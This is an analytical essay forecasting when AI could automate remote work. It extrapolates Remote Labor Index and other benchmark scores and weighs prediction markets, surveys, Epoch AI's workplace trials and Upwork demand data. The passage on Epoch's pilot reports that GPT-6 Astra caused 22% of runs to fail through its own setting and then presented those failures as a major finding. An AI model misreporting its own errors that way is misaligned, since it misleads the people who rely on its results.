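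Even within a single field, tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. METR found that a video's length was a poor predictor of how hard questions about it were, and that the relation between human time and AI success on a set of graduate-level science questions weakened as models approached the maximum score. On SWE-Lancer, where all the jobs are software work, a job's price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price is only a stand-in for time, but METR had still expected a relation. Naam adds that the time horizon for real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

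For mixed remote work, the flat curve also changes which projects a forecaster should expect AI to complete last. If the curve were steep, AI would become able to do longer projects as its time horizon grew, and the longest would come last. On the Remote Labor Index, AI may be able to do a week of coding before it can do a short music transcription, so the date when it can do the last projects depends on how fast it improves at the particular skills it lacks.

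## What dates the trends give when extended

If a forecaster can't use a time horizon for software to estimate when AI could do mixed remote work, they can extend the scores of a paid-work suite instead. For the Remote Labor Index, the calculation starts from two scores. Mazeika and colleagues reported 2.5% for the best agent at the end of October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5 in July 2026.

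### Three curves through two scores

A straight line through the two scores assumes that the automation rate gains the same number of percentage points every month. An exponential curve assumes that it grows by the same percentage every month. A *log-odds extrapolation* assumes that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by the same percentage every month. This gives an S-shaped curve that climbs fastest at 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%.

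One formula gives the date for all three curves. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two scores, T the time between them, and q the score whose date the forecaster wants. The time from the second score to q is

t = T × (f(q) − f(p₂)) / (f(p₂) − f(p₁))

The function f(p) is p for the straight line, ln p for the exponential curve, and ln(p/(1 − p)) for log-odds. The two scores are 6 and 38 projects out of 240. About 8.5 months passed between them, from the end of October to the middle of July.

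| Curve | f(2.5%) | f(15.8%) | f(50%) | f(90%) | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −3.69 | −1.84 | −0.69 | −0.11 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Log-odds | −3.66 | −1.67 | 0 | 2.20 | 7.1 | 16.5 |
| Straight line | 0.025 | 0.158 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.8 | 47.3 |

The log-odds curve, for example, reaches 50% after 8.5 × (0 + 1.67) / (−1.67 + 3.66), or 7.1 months. If the count starts in mid-July 2026, the exponential curve reaches 50% in late December 2026, the log-odds curve in February 2027 and the straight line in May 2028. They reach 90% in March 2027, at the end of November 2027 and in June 2030, respectively.

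The exponential curve can't be right for long, since it passes 100% at the end of March 2027. Extending the trend in log-odds avoids that problem. Manus succeeded on 6 projects and failed 234, which is odds of 1 to 39. Fable 5's odds were 1 to 5.3, about seven times better, so the odds had doubled roughly every three months. Reaching a score of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, takes another two and a half doublings.

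### How far chance could move the date

Six successes are a small number to build a trend on. A standard way to find the range around a score is the Wilson interval, which treats the projects as a random sample of similar work:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is 240, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For Manus, the numerator is 0.033 ± 0.0213 and the denominator is 1.016, so the interval runs from 1.2% to 5.3%. The same calculation gives 11.8% to 21.0% for Fable 5.

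The uncertainty in the date depends on the standard error of each log-odds, which is √(1/k + 1/(n − k)) for k successes out of n. It is 0.41 for Manus and 0.18 for Fable 5. If both log-odds are normally distributed with those standard errors, the projected date for reaching 50% has a 95% range from late November 2026 to mid-September 2027. This range of almost ten months reflects chance alone and does not include doubt about the shape of the curve.

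Other choices move the date as well. Each row of the next table changes one input to the log-odds calculation.

| Change | Date for 50% |
|---|---|
| None | February 2027 |
| Manus completes 5 projects instead of 6 | End of January 2027 |
| Manus completes 7 projects instead of 6 | Early March 2027 |
| Time runs from June 2025, when Manus did most of its work, to June 2026, when Fable 5 came out | April 2027 |
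| The starting score is 6.25%, to allow for better tools | Early September 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 (8.3%) replaces Fable 5 | November 2027 |

The last row shows how much the dates depend on a single model. Without Fable 5, the best score in July was Opus 4.8's 20 projects, and the date for 50% is nine months later. The date for 90% moves from the end of 2027 to February 2029.

The row about tools adjusts for the better test setup in July. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 6.25% with the new setup and GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% with the old one. If the setup accounted for that whole difference, the starting score should also be 6.25%. That surely overstates the setup's effect, since GPT-5.5 is also the better model. The true correction is probably between zero and seven months.

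The floor also distorts the trend by hiding early progress. If each project had 20 independent requirements, an AI that improved from a 60% to a 75% chance of meeting each one would raise its expected score only from about 0 to 0.8 projects out of 240. A forecaster who looks only at the score may therefore mistake years of steady improvement for a sudden start.

### November's scores

Two points can't show which curve is right, because all three pass through both. Later scores can. By November 9, just under four months after the July results, the three curves gave these values:

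| | Automation rate on November 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 36% |
| Log-odds | 32% |
| Straight line | 22% |
| Actual best score (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% |

The actual score was higher than all three projections, and the exponential curve came closest. Sampling error is too small to explain the straight line's miss, since the 95% interval for 99 successes out of 240 is 35% to 48%.

The same test in September would have led to the opposite conclusion. Fable 5.1, available by early September, scored 17.9%, while the straight line gave about 19% for that date and the log-odds curve 22%. Opus 5.5 came out later that month and scored 21.3%, still below the log-odds curve. Then Fable 5.2 almost doubled the record in about six weeks. The best score seems to jump when a strong model arrives, so any smooth curve will look wrong just before or just after a jump.

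The next table repeats the calculation as a forecaster would have made it at three different times. In February 2026, Opus 4.5 had the best score, 3.75% (9 projects).

| Second score used | Exponential, 50% | Log-odds, 50% | Straight line, 50% | Log-odds, 90% | Straight line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 (3.75%) | December 2027 | May 2028 | Late 2036 | Late 2029 | 2046 |
| July 2026 (15.8%) | December 2026 | February 2027 | May 2028 | November 2027 | June 2030 |
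| November 2026 (41.3%) | December 2026 | December 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |

New scores over nine months moved the straight line's date for 50% almost ten years earlier. The February dates rested on a difference of three projects between Manus and Opus 4.5, which chance could easily have produced, so they deserved very little weight at the time. People who cited the index as evidence for slow automation were in effect relying on those dates.

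With the November score, the choice of curve no longer changes the 50% date much, and it changes the 90% date by about six months. Correcting for better tools, by starting from 6.25% instead of 2.5%, also has less effect than before. It moves the log-odds date for 90% from August to December 2027.

The extrapolated dates depend on one company's models as much as before. If Opus 5.5's 21.3% had been the best score in November, extending the log-odds trend would give June 2027 for 50% and May 2028 for 90%. Those dates are reasonable for forecasting when several developers, not just one, will have models that reach these scores.

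The dates for 90% also assume that a perfect AI would score 100%. Evaluators sometimes disagree, and clients' tastes differ, so the real maximum may be lower. If evaluators would reject one in ten deliverables even from a flawless worker, the S-shaped curve would level off at 90%, and f(p) would become ln(p/(0.9 − p)). The date for 50% would move by only a few days. The date for 80% would move from late May to mid-July 2027, and the curve would never quite reach 90%. Nobody has measured the maximum, which is a good reason to distrust any date for a score in the nineties.

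### The same calculation for other suites

Extending the trend on GDPval overestimated later scores, which were near the top of the scale. The best score was 47.6% in September 2025 and 74.1% in December. A straight line through those two points passes 100% in March 2026. A straight line in log-odds, which produces an S-shaped curve, gives 90% for March and 93% for April. The actual scores were 83.0% and 84.9%, so even the S-shaped curve was too high, probably because graders sometimes prefer the expert's work for reasons of taste. On the Remote Labor Index, the same method underestimated the scores.

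Extending the September and April scores in log-odds instead gives 90% around June 2026. OpenAI hasn't published an official win-or-tie rate since April, so that date is untested. For SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, extending the scores from February 2025 and February 2026 gives 90% around the end of May 2026, which is also untested.

APEX-Agents allows a partial test of extending a trend. On the original version, the best pass rate rose from 24.0% in January 2026 to 45.0% in June. Extending a log-odds curve through those scores gives 58% for early September and 65% for late October. The best scores on the revised version at those times were 68.6% and 82.4%. The revision explains some of the difference, but the best score on the revised version also rose by about 14 percentage points between those dates, compared with 7 on the curve.

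The next table compares the four paid-work suites with four academic benchmarks. The academic scores are for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Cybench consists of professional cybersecurity competition tasks, and FrontierMath consists of very hard math problems whose answers software can check.

| Test | Type | Scores used | Odds of success double every | Date for 50% |
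|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Academic | 55.0% and 80.9% | 6.7 months | Before December 2024 |
| Cybench | Academic | 35% and 82% | 3.9 months | April 2025 |
| SWE-Lancer, coding | Paid work | 26.2% and 81.4% | 3.3 months | July 2025 |
| OSWorld | Academic | 24.5% and 72.6% | 4.0 months | Second half of 2025 |
| GDPval | Paid work | 47.6% and 84.9% | 2.7 months | October 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Academic | 2.0% and 40.7% | 2.4 months | February 2026 |
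| APEX-Agents, original version | Paid work | 24.0% and 45.0% | 3.6 months | July 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid work | 2.5% and 41.3% | 2.6 months | December 2026 |

The choice of paid-work suite affects the forecast date more than the choice between paid work and academic benchmarks. The paid-work suites reach 50% at dates that span 17 months. The average date for the academic benchmarks is eight or nine months earlier than the average for the paid-work suites, or about five months earlier if the Remote Labor Index is excluded. As anchors, SWE-Lancer and GDPval give dates similar to those from OSWorld, while the Remote Labor Index gives dates more than a year later.

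The comparison is rough. The eight tests were chosen because their scores were convenient to use, not systematically, and 50% on GDPval, which counts wins and ties, is not equivalent to 50% on a suite that counts completed projects. Changes to the tests also account for part of some of the rises. Still, the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index have doubled about as fast as those on any of the other tests, a result that seems too clear to be an accident of the selection, though better tools account for part of it.

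The index reaches 50% late because it started so low. Its starting odds were 1 to 39, about 13 times worse than the 1 to 3 at which APEX-Agents started. At a doubling time of 2.6 months, making up that difference takes almost ten months.

### Bets on the scores

People have forecast scores on the Remote Labor Index directly, on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on questions. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* asks for the highest automation rate by the end of 2026. In February, when the best score was about 4%, the prices implied these probabilities:

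| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The traders' median forecast was a score of about 30%. Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 41.3%, but the traders had put the chance of a score of 40% or more at about one in three. Extrapolating the February scores in log-odds gives only 12% for the end of December, so the twenty traders did far better than the formula. They may have reasoned from other benchmarks, where scores had risen quickly after a low start.

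The market's rules leave some doubt about how it will resolve. They count only official releases from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, while Fable 5.2's score comes from Anthropic's announcement. They also require that the AI's computing cost no more than the wages of people doing the same work, which could matter for a model that runs on a large budget.

A smaller market, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, had only seven traders in March 2026. They gave 2027 a 65% probability and 2028 a 19% probability. With the November scores, the log-odds trend reaches 80% in late May 2027. Seven traders betting small amounts of play money are weak evidence, but they were right to ignore the curve available then, which reached 80% only in 2029.

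The larger market copies a question from a yearly survey by AI Digest, which AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced. The previous year's survey contained no paid-work suite, so it shows only how well people forecast academic scores. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to Epoch AI, their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compared with the results as follows:

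| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath were good partly because many participants answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI suggests that the Cybench forecasts missed because some people assumed the tasks would stay hard instead of extending the existing trend, and some thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected the score to rise quickly to its ceiling, as scores often do in the middle of an S-shaped curve, but it stopped short.

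The same people did worse on an economic question. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also found that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, contrary to the usual belief that people overrate how useful AI will be.

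Cotra's 2026 forecast for academic benchmarks extended the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number. The top score was 154 at the beginning of the year and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of December. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by early November. Fable 5.2 therefore beat the extended trend on both academic benchmarks and the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that its jump on the latter was partly a general improvement and not just an improvement at freelance design.

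Forecasting benchmark scores accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate timeline. The AI Futures Project notes that the participants' accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030, their median date. But participants who expected it after 2030 forecast the scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. A likely explanation, given by Epoch AI, is that people can agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. It contrasts Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who argues that human-level AI is decades away, with Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects it much sooner.

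### Published dates for milestones

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts that extend different quantities to predict a different milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
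| Trend in how much AI speeds up software research for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |

The log-odds date for 90% on the Remote Labor Index, August 2027, falls in the middle of these. Extending a paid-work suite therefore doesn't currently give later dates than extending measures of AI research. It did in February 2026, when the index gave late 2029 for the same score. Forecasts from other evidence have also moved earlier, including the one that Kokotajlo and colleagues updated in April. By November, the METR estimate showed a speed-up so large that even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given it a probability below 4% less than three months earlier.

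The two sets of dates agree partly by coincidence. A forecaster who required 95% on the index would get November 2027 with the log-odds curve, and one who used the straight line for 90% would get February 2028. The two sets are also not independent, because if AI is already speeding up AI research, as METR estimates, both the index and the research measures will rise faster than a fixed curve allows. Lifland and colleagues include this effect in their full model, which is one reason its date is the earliest, but none of the three curves for the index includes it.

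Surveys of a wider group gave later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that began in April 2026, found that the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2028, and the public gave 2037. All three groups expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between 3 and 4 hours. Press reports in November put the best models' 50% horizon at about a work week. 80% horizons have usually been a quarter to a sixth as long, so the best models may already be close to eight hours at 80%. METR considers measurements of horizons this long unreliable, so the experts' date could still be right, but it looks several years too late.

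Forecasts for the economy show much smaller changes. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines predictions from many users, the median forecast in October 2026 was for overall US employment to be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts.

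These forecasts are compatible with a score of 90% in 2027 if employers are slow to use what AI can do. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus points out that the number of photo-processing jobs took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made most of the work unnecessary. The forecaster also expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace the old ones.

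## What a high score would show about jobs and milestones

If the recent trend holds, an AI could complete 90% of the Remote Labor Index in 2027. That score alone would support only the claim that AI can do projects like these from a complete brief. Forecasters usually want to make broader claims, each of which needs a further premise.

| Claim | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|
| AI can do the task from a complete brief | The suite's tasks are typical of their kind, and the AI hasn't practised on them |
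| AI can do the task inside a workplace | It can find missing context, work safely in live systems and notice its own mistakes |
| AI can do the whole job | The known tasks add up to the job, and neither customers nor institutions insist on a person |
| AI can do most remote work | The same is true in most occupations, including those that no suite covers |

Even the narrowest claim is about an average, so a client who wants a ring altered can't learn from it whether AI can alter rings. The index has only about ten projects in each of its 23 categories, and an AI that completed all ten in one category could still have a true success rate there as low as 74% (at 95% confidence).

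### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

An employer can test the premise about workplaces by giving AI its own staff's work. Ho did this for Epoch AI in February 2026 with three tasks from his job. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, to match the effort he would make on an ordinary working day.

One task was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty adjustable settings. Claude Code had a nearly complete brief, with the paper, the original site, descriptions of the graphs and the allowed range for each setting. It built a working site, but the site predicted far too little growth in the world economy and lacked a mode for comparing scenarios.

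For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write up a survey of AI forecasts. It attributed the forecasters' wrong predictions on Cybench to a lack of public attention to cybersecurity tests, but Ho saw no justification for this. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links but also made new errors.

Ho needs about two hours to publish a finished article. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the text across and began reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but garbled the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than ten thousand subscribers. A mistake like that would fail one task on a test suite, but it could do lasting damage in a live system, so a person has to supervise the agent.

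Ho based his forecast for the website partly on METR's trend. He expected AI to complete day-long software tasks half the time by December, and guessed that the website would take a person several days. According to press reports in November, the best models could already handle tasks of about a work week, so by the same reasoning his forecast of late 2027 now looks too late.

Ho had no trend to extend for the article. He expected AI companies to prioritize coding over writing, because the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Good writing is also hard to measure, which makes it hard to train for. Ho finds writing an article much easier than rebuilding the website, but he expected AI to take at least a year longer to learn to write one.

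In October, Hong and colleagues published a larger version of the experiment, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, they gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task and no human help, so the trial tested whether AI could find and use context, but not whether it could learn from a colleague's corrections.

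The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

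A score of 65% doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to doing the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, such as suggesting promising research directions, and missed harder ones, such as turning a direction into a workable experiment. The researchers would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

Epoch had already removed one task from the test, which was making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the 65% is an average over 11 tasks, keeping the chart as a twelfth task with full marks would have raised it to about 68%. A forecaster who uses this test should therefore count the tasks Epoch retires as well as follow the average score. If Epoch keeps retiring tasks once AI can do them, the average may never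 get near 100%, no matter how much work the staff hand over to AI.

Hong found in November that even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's general AI capabilities index, fell short of the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had recently completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index, so a model can satisfy many freelance clients and still fall short as a colleague. This is some evidence that the workplace premise is demanding. But Epoch wrote both the tasks and the standard, and its tasks differ from those in the Remote Labor Index in more than the amount of context.

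### From tasks to a whole job

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a framework covering 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, gives several reasons why AI could do many of an occupation's tasks without ending the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need a person to hold accountable, or the work may require someone on site. The last reason matters little for remote work, but the others still apply. For example, a company may want a named accountant to sign its accounts even if AI prepared every page.

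Lower costs can also increase demand. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the hours in a job, at no cost and with nothing to check. Each worker can then produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. Whether jobs disappear depends on how much more work customers buy:

| Share of hours AI takes over | Output per worker | Workers needed if demand stays the same | Workers needed if demand doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
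| 50% | 2× | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 5× | 20% | 40% |
| 95% | 20× | 5% | 10% |

The same 80% could thus leave anything from a fifth of the workers, if demand stayed the same, to all of them, if demand grew fivefold. A paid-work suite might help estimate s, but it doesn't measure demand. It may also overstate s, because it leaves out some of the hours that stay with people, such as those spent talking to clients or checking AI's work.

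To extend a result on single jobs to most remote work, a forecaster has to make an assumption about work that no suite covers. The Remote Labor Index has projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, or 36%. If all categories were the same size and an AI could do 90% of the work in those 23, it could do about 32% of the total. To reach half, it would have to do about 28% of the work in the other 41 categories. That seems likely, since those categories include content writing, which AI was already doing in 2025. To reach 90% of the total, it would have to do 90% of the rest, including the jobs that depend on conversations with a client or a team. Salaried employees do most remote work, and Upwork accounts for only a small part of it.

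### What happened to freelance demand

The steps from a high score to lost work should be shortest in freelancing, because a single project is often the whole job. If automation rates translate into lost work, the effects should appear on Upwork before they appear in offices.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It gave each type of work an *exposure score*, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could speed up by at least half without a loss of quality. It then compared how contracts changed after the release of ChatGPT in more and less exposed work. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected the whole platform equally, such as a general slowdown.

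The number of contracts for translation, the type of work most exposed to AI, fell by 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the difference was 9.6%. A freelancer's profile, education and ratings also became less useful for predicting how many contracts they would get, while their price became more useful. In the last four quarters, demand in exposed fields also moved towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang read this as *commoditization*, in which clients come to see freelancers as interchangeable because AI evens out the quality of their work. The evidence for the move to cheaper workers is weaker than the rest. When Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores at random among the types of work, they got an effect at least that large about 12% of the time.

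Their estimates assume that the effect grows in a straight line with exposure, so they also imply a fall for every other type of work:

| Type of work | Exposure score | Implied fall since ChatGPT | Implied fall in the last four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Article and blog writing | 0.615 | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 0.18 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Animation | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
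| Graphic design | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio production | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Remote Labor Index mostly contains the kinds of work at the bottom of the table. Design and audio are in that group, so Siddiq and Zhang use them as the baseline for measuring AI's effect. If AI had already been taking work from designers, their method would not have shown it, and their estimate for translators would be too low. The 7.0% figure mostly reflects text work, and the index contains no content writing.

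The sample includes only freelancers who had a contract in 2022 and whose profiles were still visible in March 2026. It leaves out people who closed their accounts or started after 2022, so it can't show how much the platform as a whole grew or shrank.

Job postings fell much faster. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. These counts have no comparison group, so how much of the fall AI caused is unknown.

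Upwork's managers did blame AI for part of it, telling investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. At least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, yet the best AI at the time could complete only about 4% of the index. How could AI take away small jobs that it mostly couldn't do?

Some of the lost jobs were probably in writing and translation, where AI was much better than it was at design. But clients who do a job themselves with AI also don't need work as good as a professional's. In OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), an analysis of more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users, 43.5% of the messages about occupation-specific work concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. A shop owner who makes a passable poster this way no longer hires someone to make it, although the poster might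 fail the index's standard. The automation rate doesn't count such cases, so demand can fall while the rate stays low.

Demand can also rise as AI improves. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study that OpenAI and Upwork published on November 10, 2026, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives some of the figures. Fixed-price postings related to AI had budgets about 52% higher than others for the same type of work in the same month. Advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to be buying bigger projects and paying roughly the same per hour, although the figures come from different sets of contracts and don't show that AI caused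 the difference.

Huxiu's figures suggest lower pay instead. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. The two findings can both be true, because the earlier one compares AI-related jobs with other jobs, while Huxiu's compares them with the same category a year earlier. Huxiu's figures also imply that total spending on these contracts rose by about 65%.

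None of this confirms or refutes an automation rate. The contract data end in March 2026 and the budget data in April, when the best rate was still about 4%, so they can't show what happened after it reached 15.8% in July or 41.3% in November. A useful test would use postings from the index's own categories since July and record whether each client hired someone, used AI or gave up on the project. If demand for 3D work and animation had hardly changed a year after AI could do most of it, that would suggest the index overstates what AI can do for a real client, or that clients are slow to change. Telling these apart would take a survey of clients.

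### Which milestone a suite can date

A forecaster might accept all the premises about jobs and still be using the wrong suite, because the milestone involves other work.

| Milestone | Suite with the most relevant tasks | Important work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does most freelance design, video and 3D work | Remote Labor Index | Revisions after a client's comments |
| AI that does most software jobs | SWE-Lancer | Deciding what to build, and maintaining it for years |
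| AI that does most remote work | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index together | Conversation, and context that builds up over months |
| AI that replaces the best AI researchers | GDPx, for its tasks in AI research | Choosing research directions and running many projects at once |

Paid-work suites cover AI research worse than any other milestone. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly criticizes AI forecasts in general for often extrapolating from whatever is easy to measure. Even METR's software tasks leave out much of a researcher's job, such as coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear test of success. O\*NET, the database behind GDPval, is also too vague to help. Its nearest occupation to an AI researcher begins with the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything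 an engineer does.

Denain, Kwon and Ho, who wrote the proposal, instead listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, in six categories. One group of tasks involves watching training runs and catching problems before they waste computing time. They rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. Repeating the ratings would give forecasters a trend more closely related to the milestone than any score on freelance work. The ratings are subjective, though, and the milestone might not require every task. For example, AI systems that can pass information directly to each other may never need to write a memo summarizing their results.

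The projects in the Remote Labor Index are so different from AI research that a low score doesn't rule out AI replacing AI researchers soon. An AI could also complete nearly every project in the index and still be poor at choosing experiments, as GPT-6 Astra was in Epoch's pilot.

Many people would object that the same model writes code, reads charts and plans projects, and that a better model usually does better at nearly everything. On this view, an AI good enough to replace the best researchers could also make an acceptable picture of a ring, or write software that makes one. If AI still fails at most freelance projects, it is probably not close to replacing anyone's best researchers.

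Epoch's capability index gives this objection some support. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a general score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with 170 for math and 164 for software. At the index's earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, the six-point gap between the model's math and its software is worth less than five months of progress. General scores also put four recent models in nearly the same order as the Remote Labor Index does:

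| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

Four models are too few to prove much, and Lee's earlier figures for two of them are 2 to 3 points lower than those in the table. The index is also made of benchmarks, so it can't show how far design lags behind math. Other evidence suggests a longer lag. In February 2026, the best model solved 81.4% of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, while the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. The estimate Ho cites would put visual computer use about three years behind software.

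Someone who believes in general capability can argue that scores near zero hide progress. That is plausible, but if it is true, a score near zero isn't strong evidence that AI is far from the milestone.

The disagreement is about how likely a low score would be if AI were about to replace AI researchers. The invented figures below are for a forecaster who starts with even odds that this will happen within two years. In these figures, a low score is 80% likely if it takes longer.

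| Forecaster's view | Chance of a low score if the milestone is near | Odds after a low score | Odds after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design can lag far behind research | 60% | 43% | 67% |
| Capability shows everywhere | 20% | 20% | 80% |

A low score hardly changes the forecast of someone who thinks AI's design skills can lag behind its other skills, but it cuts the probability by more than half for someone who thinks AI capability is general. The lag view fits the evidence from software better, so forecasters were reasonable to keep early dates for AI research while the Remote Labor Index stood at 2.5%. By the same logic, they should not count the jump to 41.3% as strong support for those dates. Epoch AI wrote in October that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.
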